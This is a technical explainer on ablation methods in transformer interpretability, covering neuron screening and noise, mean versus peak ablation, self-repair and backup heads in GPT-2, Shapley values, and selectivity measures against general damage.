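Attention weights also come from a softmax, so they can saturate in the same way. If an induction head already puts 0.999 of its attention on the right position, slightly weakening the match barely changes the weight. A neuron that helps produce the match then has a gradient near zero, even if removing its whole contribution would make the head attend elsewhere. The gradient can also be exactly zero. In the earlier example of a component that outputs $+1$ or $-1$ and a next layer that squares it, the intact model is at the minimum of the loss, so the estimated damage is 0, but with squared error the true damage under mean ablation is 1.

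The usual remedy is to screen neurons by gradient and then ablate only the shortlist. A researcher might take the 500 neurons in GPT-2 small with the largest estimates in absolute value, mean-ablate each one, and rank them by the measured damage. Ablating another 500 neurons, drawn at random from the remainder, gives a rough check on what the screening missed. Even if none of the random 500 turns out to be important, up to 0.6% of the remainder, or about 220 neurons, could still be important at 95% confidence.

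Gradient estimates also don't measure interactions between neurons. The estimate for a group is the sum of the individual estimates, so measuring the effect of a group of redundant neurons requires an exact ablation of the whole group.

### The largest of 36,864 scores

Ablating a neuron with no average effect still raises the loss slightly on some sequences and lowers it on others, so the neuron's measured damage is not exactly zero. If the damage varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, the standard error over 400 sequences is 0.001 nats. Suppose every neuron in GPT-2 small had a true damage of zero and the scores behaved like independent draws from a normal distribution. The largest of the 36,864 scores would still average about 0.0042 nats, or a little over four standard errors. The largest of 144 such scores, one for each attention head, would average only about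 2.6 standard errors, so noise inflates the top neuron scores more than the top head scores.

The top 100 of these neurons would average about 3.1 standard errors. Their damages would add up to 0.31 nats on the sequences the researcher used to select them, and to roughly zero on new ones. Noise can also hide a real effect, because about 50 neurons with no effect would score above 0.003 nats by chance. A neuron whose true damage is 0.003 nats would therefore typically rank around fiftieth.

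The top neurons therefore need to be scored again on fresh data, and only the second set of scores should be reported. This is easy for induction, because a program can generate unlimited new random sequences. The second round can also be far more precise while using fewer runs. Testing 100 neurons on 40,000 sequences each takes 4 million runs, compared with 14.7 million for the first round, and reduces the standard error to 0.0001. A cut-off is still necessary because any of the 100 neurons could score high by chance. To keep the probability of any false positive below 5%, a neuron's second score should exceed about 3.3 standard errors. Without a second round, the corresponding cut-off for all 36,864 neurons is 4.7 standard errors.

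These figures are probably optimistic for real neurons. Many of them are active on only a few tokens, so their average damage depends on a handful of sequences, and chance can produce more extreme averages than a normal distribution predicts. Gradient estimates have the same problem because they are also averages over a sample.

### Neurons whose mean is an untypical value

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.05, so mean ablation removes the signal and barely changes the activation on the other tokens. If a neuron instead has an activation of 0 on half of the tokens and 4 on the other half, its mean is 2, a value it never takes. Later layers then receive a half-strength signal at every position, and some of the damage may come from this unfamiliar value rather than from the missing information.

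Even the small shift of the first neuron matters when a researcher removes many neurons at once. A layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. If all were like the first one, with output vectors of equal length in unrelated directions, replacing them all with their means would add to every position a vector about 2.8 times as long as a single neuron's output vector, even where no neuron was active.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposed *peak ablation*, which replaces an activation with its most common value. The method sorts a neuron's activations into bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin. In the first example the peak is 0, so peak ablation leaves the inactive positions unchanged. (In GPT-2 the resting value is usually slightly negative, because the activation function has outputs as low as −0.17.) The second example has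 two equal peaks, and the choice between them depends on the sample.

Their experiments did not use MLP neurons. The "neurons" were single coordinates of the attention heads' outputs before the output matrix, which Pochinkov and colleagues preferred because no activation function favours positive values there. They selected coordinates at random, with three seeds, and measured the loss on general text. After the removal of half of all coordinates, the results for two language models were:

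| Model | Intact loss | Peak | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 2.24 | 2.93 ± 0.01 | 3.09 ± 0.14 | 3.19 ± 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.89 | 2.35 ± 0.08 | 2.43 ± 0.07 | 2.49 ± 0.06 |

Peak ablation did the least harm in both, but its advantage over mean ablation was about the size of the variation between seeds. Resampling did far more harm, with losses above 4. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, peak ablation did slightly more harm than mean or zero ablation once 90% of the coordinates were ablated. Most of the coordinates had roughly symmetric distributions centred on zero, so their peak and mean were both close to zero. The choice could matter more for MLP neurons, whose activations are often skewed, but this experiment can't confirm that or show how peak ablation would change a ranking.

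For a shortlisted neuron, the simplest solution is to try the mean, the peak and zero as the constant that replaces its activation. The lowest of the three damages is the closest to the damage from the optimal constant, as long as the researcher chooses the constant on one set of sequences and measures the damage on another.

### Neurons that change the normalisation scale

A neuron can affect predictions without favouring any particular token. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If a neuron adds a vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores, it changes no logit directly, but it makes the stream larger. The model then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits towards each other and makes the model less confident. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) call such neurons entropy neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in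 Language Models* and use induction as a case study.

Suppose the stream has length 10 and the neuron adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The new length is 11.2, so the logits shrink by 11%. In the earlier example with 9,900 possible tokens, an induction head gave the copied token a lead of 12. The neuron reduces this lead to 10.7. If the copied token is correct, the loss rises from 0.06 to 0.20 nats. If it is wrong, the loss falls from 12.1 to 10.9. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss if the copied token is wrong more than about 11% of the time.

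Copying is always right on an induction test set, so removing this neuron's contribution would lower the loss there and give the neuron negative damage. The neuron could still be useful on ordinary text, where repeated words often have different continuations. Mean ablation would show less of this effect if the neuron were active everywhere, since the mean would preserve most of the extra length. The gradient estimate includes the normalisation because the backward pass goes through it, but a score based only on a neuron's direct contribution to the logits would miss this neuron completely.

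### Comparing neurons with heads

If the top head has a damage of 0.5 nats and the top neuron 0.01, attention is not necessarily fifty times as important as the MLP layers. Overwriting a neuron removes variation along one direction. Overwriting a head in GPT-2 small removes variation in up to 64 dimensions, and also everything the head brought from other positions. A fairer comparison sets one head against a group of neurons, but there are several reasonable ways to choose the size of the group:

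| Quantity to match | Neurons per head in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Dimensions of the output | 64 |
| Number of weights | 128 |
| Share of all components of that type | 256 |

The second row excludes biases. A head has four matrices of 768 × 64 weights, or 196,608 in total, while a neuron has an input vector and an output vector of 768 weights each. Another option is to match heads and groups of neurons by the average size of the change that ablating them makes to the residual stream, which avoids comparing a head with a large output to a group of nearly inactive neurons.

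When comparing neurons with attention heads, how the researcher chooses the neurons matters as much as how many are chosen. Ablating a head removes all 64 of its dimensions, including any that aren't useful. Picking the best 64 neurons from the whole model is more like picking the best 64 coordinates from all 144 heads. One way to make the comparison more even is to rank both types on separate data, then remove the same fraction of each, such as the top 14 heads and the top 3,584 neurons.

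### Recent results with groups of neurons

Three studies from 2026 removed groups of neurons from larger models. They show how much a small group of neurons can matter and how strongly the result depends on the replacement value. None of them ranked neurons by damage to an induction loss or by ablating neurons one at a time.

Han and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest estimates (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model) and ablated them while the model did a different task. Ablating neurons selected on one language task lowered accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points on other language tasks, but by only 0.46 on tasks from the other three areas. Testing on other tasks protects against the selection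 problem. However, three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a word such as "this" or "those" and its noun, so some of the transfer was between close variants of one task.

These results come from counterfactual ablation, in which the replacement values came from prompts edited to have a different correct answer, and so were evidence for the wrong answer. Han and colleagues also tried mean and zero ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same area, with the drop on tasks in other areas in brackets.

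| Area | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

Ablating the neurons did more harm within their own area under every method, which supports the paper's claim that different kinds of task rely on different neurons. But mean ablation did about a third as much damage as counterfactual ablation for language, and an eighth as much for physical reasoning. Mean and zero ablation also rank the language and formal reasoning neurons in opposite orders of importance. The comparison groups were neurons selected for other areas rather than random neurons. For the social reasoning neurons, the difference between areas was not statistically significant across the six models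 ($p = 0.074$).

Group size also had a large effect. Across all areas in the same model, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within an area and 1.2 points outside it. Ablating the top 5%, a hundred times as many neurons, lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The highest-ranked neurons therefore did the most damage per neuron and were the most specific to their area.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons specific to one of seven languages. It selected neurons whose activations in that language overlapped least with their activations in the others, and ablated them by replacing each neuron's activation with its mean over the other languages. On a multiple-choice reading test where guessing gives 25%, Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.0% before ablation. Ablating a language's neurons lowered accuracy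 in that language by an average of 4.9 points, or 22% of the margin above guessing. In SmolLM3-3B, the drop was 27% of its margin. Average accuracy in the other languages hardly changed in either model.

The replacement value probably contributes to this contrast. A mean over the other languages is close to the neurons' usual activations in those languages, so the ablation changes them much less there than in the target language. As a partial control, the study shifted random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss on the target language by an average of 0.013 nats over three random draws, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, so the size of the shift can't explain the damage. Chinese was an exception, because most of its neurons also responded to Japanese. Ablating the neurons specific to Chinese raised the Chinese loss by only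 0.01 nats on Wikipedia text, but ablating 232 neurons shared by the two languages raised it by 1.24.

Most recent models have *gated* MLP layers, which complicate mean ablation. Each neuron computes two numbers from the input and multiplies them, and the product scales the neuron's output vector. The study's main experiments replaced only one of these numbers, the gate, so the neuron's output still varied with the input through the other. Strict mean ablation requires replacing the product. When the study used the product both to select neurons and to ablate them, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage elsewhere fell from 274 to 97 in Llama-3.1-8B.

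Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, studied two models of about 7 billion parameters on answering questions about images, reading text in them, captioning them, and matching them to captions. They first found the heads that mattered most for a task, then measured how much each neuron's direct contribution to the correct answer's logits fell when they disrupted those heads. They used 7,000 images for selection and 3,000 others for testing. Masking the top 1% of neurons reduced question-answering accuracy from 65.2% to 47.4% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 67.5% to 42.9% in Qwen2.5-VL. Masking random neurons left accuracy at 64.6% and 65.9%, respectively.

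The random neurons came from all layers, whereas the selected ones were concentrated in the middle and late layers, so depth could explain part of the difference. The researchers also masked smaller groups of neurons that mattered for more than one task and compared each group with the average of ten random groups of the same size. In Qwen2.5-VL, masking the neurons shared by question answering and caption matching lowered question-answering accuracy by 26.0% of its original value, compared with 1.3% for the random groups. Because the ranking relies on direct contributions to the logits, it would miss neurons that act by changing the normalisation scale. It could also undervalue neurons that work mainly by supplying information to later heads, such as those that help an induction head find the right position.

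## Redundant and compensating components

A head whose removal does no damage may be idle, or another head may be able to do the same job. In the second case, removing one component at a time puts both heads near the bottom of the ranking, even if the model fails the task when both are removed.

### Two heads, three arrangements

Start with two heads that can each do the whole task. Removing either one costs nothing, and removing both costs $D$. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages the damage that a component adds over every possible order of removal:

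$$\phi_c = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[\Delta(S \cup \{c\}) - \Delta(S)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, $S$ is the set removed before component $c$, and $\Delta(S)$ is the damage from removing all of $S$ at once. Two heads can be removed in two orders. A head adds no damage if it is removed first and $D$ if it is removed second, so each head's Shapley value is $D/2$.

Two other arrangements give the same Shapley values:

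| Arrangement | Damage from removing either head | Damage from removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | $0$ | $D$ | $D/2$ |
| Effects add | $D/2$ | $D$ | $D/2$ |
| Both heads are needed | $D$ | $D$ | $D/2$ |

The last row describes heads that work in series, such as a previous-token head and the only induction head that depends on it. Shapley values always add up to the damage from removing all the heads, but they don't show how the heads are connected. Comparing single and joint removals does show this, because the joint damage is larger than the sum of the single damages in the first row, equal to it in the second and smaller in the third.

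The same two heads can fall into different rows depending on the metric. In the earlier example with 9,900 possible tokens, one induction head gave the copied token a lead of 12 in logits, for a loss of 0.06 nats. A second identical head would raise the lead to 24 and bring the loss almost to zero. Removing either head would then raise the loss by about 0.06 nats, while removing both would raise it by 9.2. Each removal would lower the logit difference by 12 and the joint removal would lower it by 24, so the effects add on that metric. Neither head changes its output when the other is missing. The redundancy is already present in the intact model, where the lead is larger than a low loss requires.

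In *self-repair*, by contrast, later components change their output after the ablation. A head that adds nothing to the correct logit in the intact model might add 10 once an earlier head is ablated. Logit difference reveals the first kind of redundancy but not self-repair, because the later head replaces the lost logits.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Telling the two apart requires separating what a component contributes itself from what later components do in response. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define three effects for this purpose. Let $Y$ be an output, such as the logit of the correct token. Let $a$ be the component's intact activation and $\tilde a$ its replacement, and let $m$ and $\tilde m$ be the activations of all the other components in the intact and ablated runs. Then

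$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(\tilde a, \tilde m) - Y(a, m)\\
\text{direct effect} &= Y(\tilde a, m) - Y(a, m)\\
\text{indirect effect} &= Y(a, \tilde m) - Y(a, m)
\end{aligned}$$

Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, because the model recomputes everything after the overwritten component. The direct effect is the change that results when all the other components keep their intact values. Researchers can calculate it for a logit without another run of the model, by multiplying the change in the component's output by the unembedding matrix, using the normalisation scale from the intact run. With that scale fixed, the direct and indirect effects on a logit add up to the total effect. They generally don't for cross-entropy, because it isn't linear in the logits.

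A component can directly affect a prediction only if it writes to the residual stream at the position where the model makes that prediction. In "river seven coat lamp river", the previous-token head writes at "seven", so it has no direct effect on the prediction after the second "river", and all the damage from removing it is indirect.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure self-repair as the change in the correct logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution. If ablation lowers the head's direct contribution by 0.5 but the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

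Self-repair is the same quantity as the indirect effect, provided the indirect effect includes changes in normalisation. It is a net figure, so if one later head loses 0.4 because it depended on the ablated head's output, and another gains 0.4 by taking over the ablated head's function, the measured self-repair is zero. Rushing and Nanda call a negative value for a helpful head "downstream breakage" and do not study it further.

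### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while checking whether their circuit for the two-name task was missing any parts. Three *name mover heads* copy the correct name to the output. Removing all three at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads began to contribute directly to the answer. The team selected the eight with the largest contributions and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy them, and two favour the wrong name.

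Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same heads again. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their intact outputs during this removal lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which confirms that the change in the backups reduces the damage. This further drop is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups gained, so other components presumably adjusted in turn. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

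Testing whether a circuit is sufficient doesn't reveal such backups. A smaller circuit without them came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference of 3.56, while the 26-head circuit that includes them was off by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of *completeness*, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checks whether the two still agree. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for difficult cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even the circuit with backups is incomplete.

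Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains the model to tolerate missing parts. McGrath and colleagues then found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2, but self-repair doesn't require it. McGrath and colleagues speculate instead that training itself occasionally breaks components and so favours models that can compensate.

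### Self-repair beyond the two-name task

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They resampled one whole layer at a time and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. When they resampled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to that logit, which they named the Hydra effect, and late MLP layers that normally lower the logit lowered it less. These two responses were strongest at middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

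When an MLP layer appears to repair the damage from an ablation, it may only have stopped cancelling part of the ablated component's contribution. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. By the formula above, the model has repaired $0.7x$. But the two components together contributed only $0.3x$ in the intact model, so the small total effect is a fairly good measure of the first component's worth. A small total effect is much more misleading when a dormant backup takes over.

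Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They found self-repair in many later layers of several model families, but it was partial and very noisy. When a given head was ablated, later components might restore almost none of its contribution on one token and more than all of it on another. They identified two mechanisms behind self-repair.

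The first is normalisation. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales by which the final normalisation divides the stream before and after an ablation in the last layer, the change in the correct logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it shortens the stream by enough to make $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2% change in scale has offset more than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has changed its output.

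The residual stream tends to shrink when a useful head is ablated because the head often writes in a direction that other components also write in, while the activation that replaces its output usually doesn't. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its contribution was largest, the normalisation scale fell on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zeroing. Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of normalisation at around 30%, but they describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and of the self-repair in another. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

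In the second mechanism, a few neurons partly cancel the head's output, and this cancellation weakens when the head is ablated. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most responsive neuron in the last layer restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens, so a researcher can't simply ablate a fixed list of repairing neurons along with the head.

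Rushing and Nanda worry less about rankings than about exact effect sizes, because a few components matter far more than the rest and should stay near the top even after losing half of their measured effect. Components near a cut-off are more likely to end up on the wrong side of it. The argument also assumes that repair is incomplete, but it was nearly complete for the name movers.

### Repair or standing opposition

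Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it has one. They propose that later components already oppose a component before it is ablated, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing.

They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of ablating these neurons outright, Ahmad and colleagues moved their activations in steps between the value for a true statement and the value for a matching false one. The *dose* $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway and −1 when the swap is complete. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the verdict and fitted a straight line,

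$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of the 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three doses predicted contributions at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead stay flat up to some threshold and then rise. In 52 of the 68, which Ahmad and colleagues call *counterweights*, the contribution rose as the original signal weakened. In the two-name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fitted the same linear pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

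This is good evidence that much of the response is gradual and present before any ablation. Calling it opposition goes slightly beyond that evidence. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the eight backup heads together already contributed +0.57 to the correct answer, so as a group they weren't working against it. Calling these heads a "counterweight" can only mean that they contribute less when the name movers' signal is strong. The straight line also holds only between the two natural values, and the main study covers one task at one token position.

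Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, far less than the earlier 30%. Both figures may be right, because removing a head reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping a neuron between two natural values doesn't necessarily do so. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation scales in GPT-2 small at their values in the intact model, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so normalisation can't explain most of it.

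*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found that the backup response grew gradually as it removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, one at a time from Pythia-410M. Heads that suppress copying almost stopped doing so. But when the study removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected backup heads, those backups hardly responded. The signal that drives them seems to arrive mostly through other components, so cutting one connection is not a reliable way to prevent self-repair.

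### Freezing the later components

*Pattern-preserving ablation* is the method with frozen attention patterns that Olsson and colleagues used on induction heads. The researcher reuses the patterns from an intact run in the ablated run, so later heads can't change where they attend. Those heads still compute their value vectors from the altered stream, and the MLP layers and normalisation run as usual. The result is neither the total nor the direct effect:

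| Ablation | Later attention patterns | Later value vectors and MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (total effect) | Recomputed | Recomputed |
| Pattern-preserving | Frozen | Recomputed |
| Direct effect | Frozen | Frozen |

Freezing attention patterns prevents a backup head from compensating by shifting its attention to the right token. It doesn't prevent late MLP layers from cancelling less, or remove the redundancy between two heads that both copied the right token from the start. It also hides the effect of any head that works by directing another head's attention.

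A two-layer model in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this difference can be. The researchers kept the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors from an intact run, then removed the outputs of the first-layer heads. Accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. The first layer therefore contributes almost nothing directly, but it contains the previous-token heads that the induction heads rely on, so an ordinary ablation of the whole layer would presumably have ruined performance.

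Direct and indirect effects are easy to confuse. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". To find out what one such head in Pythia-1.4B does in ordinary text, they used a method they call direct effect mean ablation. They describe it as replacing the head's output with its mean, then subtracting that mean and adding the original output back at the end of the model. Taken literally, this restores the head's direct contribution and leaves only the response of later components, so it measures the *indirect* effect.

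The choice can reverse the result. Say the head adds 2 to the correct logit, and later components respond by subtracting 1.2:

| Effect measured | Change in the correct logit |
|---|---|
| Direct | −2.0 |
| Total | −0.8 |
| Indirect | +1.2 |

The head looks very useful in the first row, moderately useful in the second and harmful in the third. Gould and colleagues report that prompts calling for a successor accounted for 38.2% of the head's total reduction in loss across 128 samples of text. Their name for the method, and the fact that these heads write the next item directly into the output, suggest that they meant the direct effect and swapped the two steps in their description. If the code followed the description, the 38.2% does not measure the direct effect.

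### Keeping one induction head at a time

Singh and colleagues also tested how much the induction heads in their model duplicate one another. The model has two attention layers, with eight heads in the second, and no MLP layers. Each prompt shows two images with arbitrary labels and then repeats one of the images, and the model must give that image's label. It was right 99.99% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random between the two labels.

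Removing any second-layer head except the strongest, Head 3, had almost no effect on accuracy. Removing Head 3 left accuracy at around 98%, so by this test even the best head contributes about two points. The researchers then kept one second-layer head at a time and switched off the others. Head 3 alone also reached about 98%, and several others did well by themselves. A head's accuracy when working alone closely followed its induction strength (its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one), a pattern that was almost invisible in the single removals.

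The heads are clearly redundant in accuracy, since Head 3 alone and the other seven together can each do nearly the whole task. Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive, which may be true of their logits. The redundancy arose without dropout, and it wasn't necessary for learning the task, since models trained with only one active second-layer head also learned it, though somewhat later. The first layer also had spare capacity, with three previous-token heads that each supported at least one of the strongest induction heads.

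Larger models can show the same pattern. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, but removing a few of them could still have a small effect if others already do the same work. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablated the five heads with the highest induction scores in several models, then the larger "community" of connected heads they belong to. Removing the five destroyed only 4.7% of the benefit from repetition in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. In four other models the five heads did matter on their own, and the damage from removing them and the damage from removing the rest of the community added up to well over the damage from removing both together. Those models are closer to the last row of the first table, where each part needs the other.

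### Designs that reveal redundancy

A researcher who suspects redundancy among 20 heads has several options, with very different costs. One run here means one pass over the whole test set:

| Design | Runs for 20 heads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all 20 together | 1 | Doesn't show which heads matter |
| Keep one of the 20 at a time | 20 | Misses heads that only work in combination |
| Remove every pair | 190 | Misses three or more interchangeable heads |
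| Exact Shapley values | About 1 million | Cost doubles with each added head |
| Shapley values from 500 random orders | Up to 10,000 | Sampling error |

The simplest plan is to remove the whole group first and test smaller sets only if the joint damage exceeds the sum of the single damages. In a large model, a leave-one-in test should switch off only the other heads in the group, because removing every other head in the model would break it. Pairwise tests are practical for a shortlist, but testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 10,296 runs. Pairwise tests also miss redundancy among three heads if any one of them is enough, because removing two leaves the third working and causes no damage.

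Sampling makes Shapley values feasible for moderate groups. For the pair of interchangeable heads, ablating a given head adds no damage in half of the orders and $D$ in the other half, so 500 random orders give a standard error of about $0.02D$. Using 500 orders for all 144 heads would take up to 72,000 runs, and tens of thousands of neurons would require too many runs without heavy approximation. The average also includes many orders in which most of the group has already been ablated. A head may therefore score highly for what it does in a badly damaged model, which could have little to do with its role in the intact one.

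Gong and colleagues propose a search that takes less compute when some important heads are already known. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the known heads missing, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. For GPT-2 small with the three name movers removed, this takes 284 runs. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when the ranking used single ablations of the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the high figure depended on removing the name movers in particular. The method did worse in twelve further tests, including some on induction, where the rank correlation with directly measured repair was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12.

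Removing many components together also harms the model in general, which is a more basic limitation of joint removal. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* tested a community of 184 of the 720 heads in GPT-2 large. Removing it destroyed 108.5% of the benefit from repetition, meaning that the model did worse on the second copy than on the first, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. Removing two control sets destroyed 20.3% and 23.9% of the benefit. Even when heads have unrelated functions, removing them together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects if the model can absorb one disturbance but not several. A large joint effect is therefore evidence of redundancy only when suitable controls don't show the same excess.

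## Telling task damage from general damage

When Xu removed all 16 attention heads from the first layer of the 51-million-parameter model, the model's accuracy at recalling a code word fell from 84% to 13%. Its loss on ordinary stories also rose from 1.71 to 3.96 nats, which means the probability of the right token fell to about a tenth of what it was. The first layer matters for recall, but a model this badly damaged would probably fail at almost anything. A head or neuron can likewise top an induction ranking because the model depends on it for predictions in general.

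### Where general damage comes from

All later layers use information that early layers supply. For example, a first-layer component might help combine the pieces of a word that spans several tokens. Removing it would degrade the input to every later layer, which would impair induction along with the model's other abilities. Mean ablation doesn't reduce this damage, because it removes the part of the activation that varies with the input, and that part carries the information.

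Ablating heads that attend mostly to the first token can also cause general damage. Attention weights sum to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an *attention sink*. In three models with about one billion active parameters each, Xu classified between 54% and 78% of the heads as first-token heads. Such a head outputs nearly the same vector at most positions, and later layers may rely on that vector being constant. Mean ablation keeps the vector, while zeroing the head removes it, so mean ablation probably reduces this kind of general damage more than any other.

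Mean ablation protects less against general damage if the ablated component helps the first token attract attention. Suppose a head gives the first token 95% of its attention, and an ablation lowers that token's attention score by 3. The token's share falls to 49%, and the head starts adding information from unrelated tokens to the residual stream. Hundreds of heads could do this at once. If overwriting the activations at the first token caused the problem, leaving them unchanged avoids it.

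A first-token head may also do useful work. Xu found one in Pythia-410M that also attended strongly to the token an induction head should copy. Removing this head alone halved the model's induction accuracy. An induction head has to attend somewhere when the text contains no match, so attention to the first token is not a good reason to drop a head from an induction ranking.

Some components matter because their output is large. Suppose a component adds a vector of length 30 to a stream whose other contents sum to a perpendicular vector of length 10. The total length is 31.6. If the component is zeroed, layer normalisation divides by a number about three times smaller, so every other contribution reaches the next layer about three times as large. Mean ablation leaves the scale unchanged if the component's vector is the same on every input, but if the vector points in a different direction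 each time, its mean is short and mean ablation disturbs the scale almost as much as zeroing does.

The replacement may also put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Mean ablation reduces this problem because the mean is usually closer than zero to the component's normal activations, but the mean can still be a value that the component never produces. Removing more components makes the problem worse, because values that are each normal on their own may never occur together.

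### Loss on ordinary text

The most direct check is to repeat the ablation on ordinary text. If the loss there hardly changes, the ablation has not damaged the model in general. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* did this in GPT-2 small with a sample of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each of its induction prompts was a sequence of 128 random tokens repeated once. The study mean-ablated the five heads with the highest induction scores, then the 25 other heads in their community, then all 30. The table shows how much the loss rose, in nats, on the second copy of the random tokens and on ordinary text.

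| Heads removed | Second copy | Ordinary text | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 induction heads | 7.44 | 0.09 | 7.35 | 83 |
| 25 other heads | 8.85 | 0.31 | 8.54 | 29 |
| All 30 | 11.55 | 0.51 | 11.04 | 23 |

The last two columns are the two common definitions of *selectivity*:

$$S_{\text{diff}} = \Delta_{\text{task}} - \Delta_{\text{control}}, \qquad S_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{task}}}{\Delta_{\text{control}}}.$$

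The difference and the ratio rank the three groups in opposite orders. The difference is task damage minus control damage, and it is highest for the largest group. The ratio is task damage per nat of control damage, and it is highest for the five induction heads. On either measure, all three ablations harm induction far more than ordinary text. But 0.51 nats of general damage is still substantial, since it exceeds the 0.4 nats that Olsson and colleagues' models gained from having 500 tokens of context instead of 50.

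An ablation that damages only induction would still raise the loss on ordinary text slightly, because names and phrases recur there and induction heads help predict them. Researchers can separate this effect by measuring the loss on tokens that continue a repeat of earlier text separately from the loss on all other tokens. A rise only on the repeated tokens is damage to induction, while a rise on the other tokens is general damage. The average loss on ordinary text can also hide severe damage to a rarely used ability, such as writing in a particular programming language.

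*The Communication Map of a Transformer* used separate replacement values for the two tests: means over repeated random tokens for the induction test, and means over the Pile for the text test. This prevents means from one kind of input from causing damage on the other, but the two columns of damage therefore come from slightly different ablations.

### When the ratio misleads

Suppose that removing one head raises the task loss by 0.02 nats and the control loss by 0.0005, while removing another raises them by 2.0 and 0.2. The ratios of task damage to control damage are 40 and 10, so the first head looks four times as selective, even though removing it barely changes either loss.

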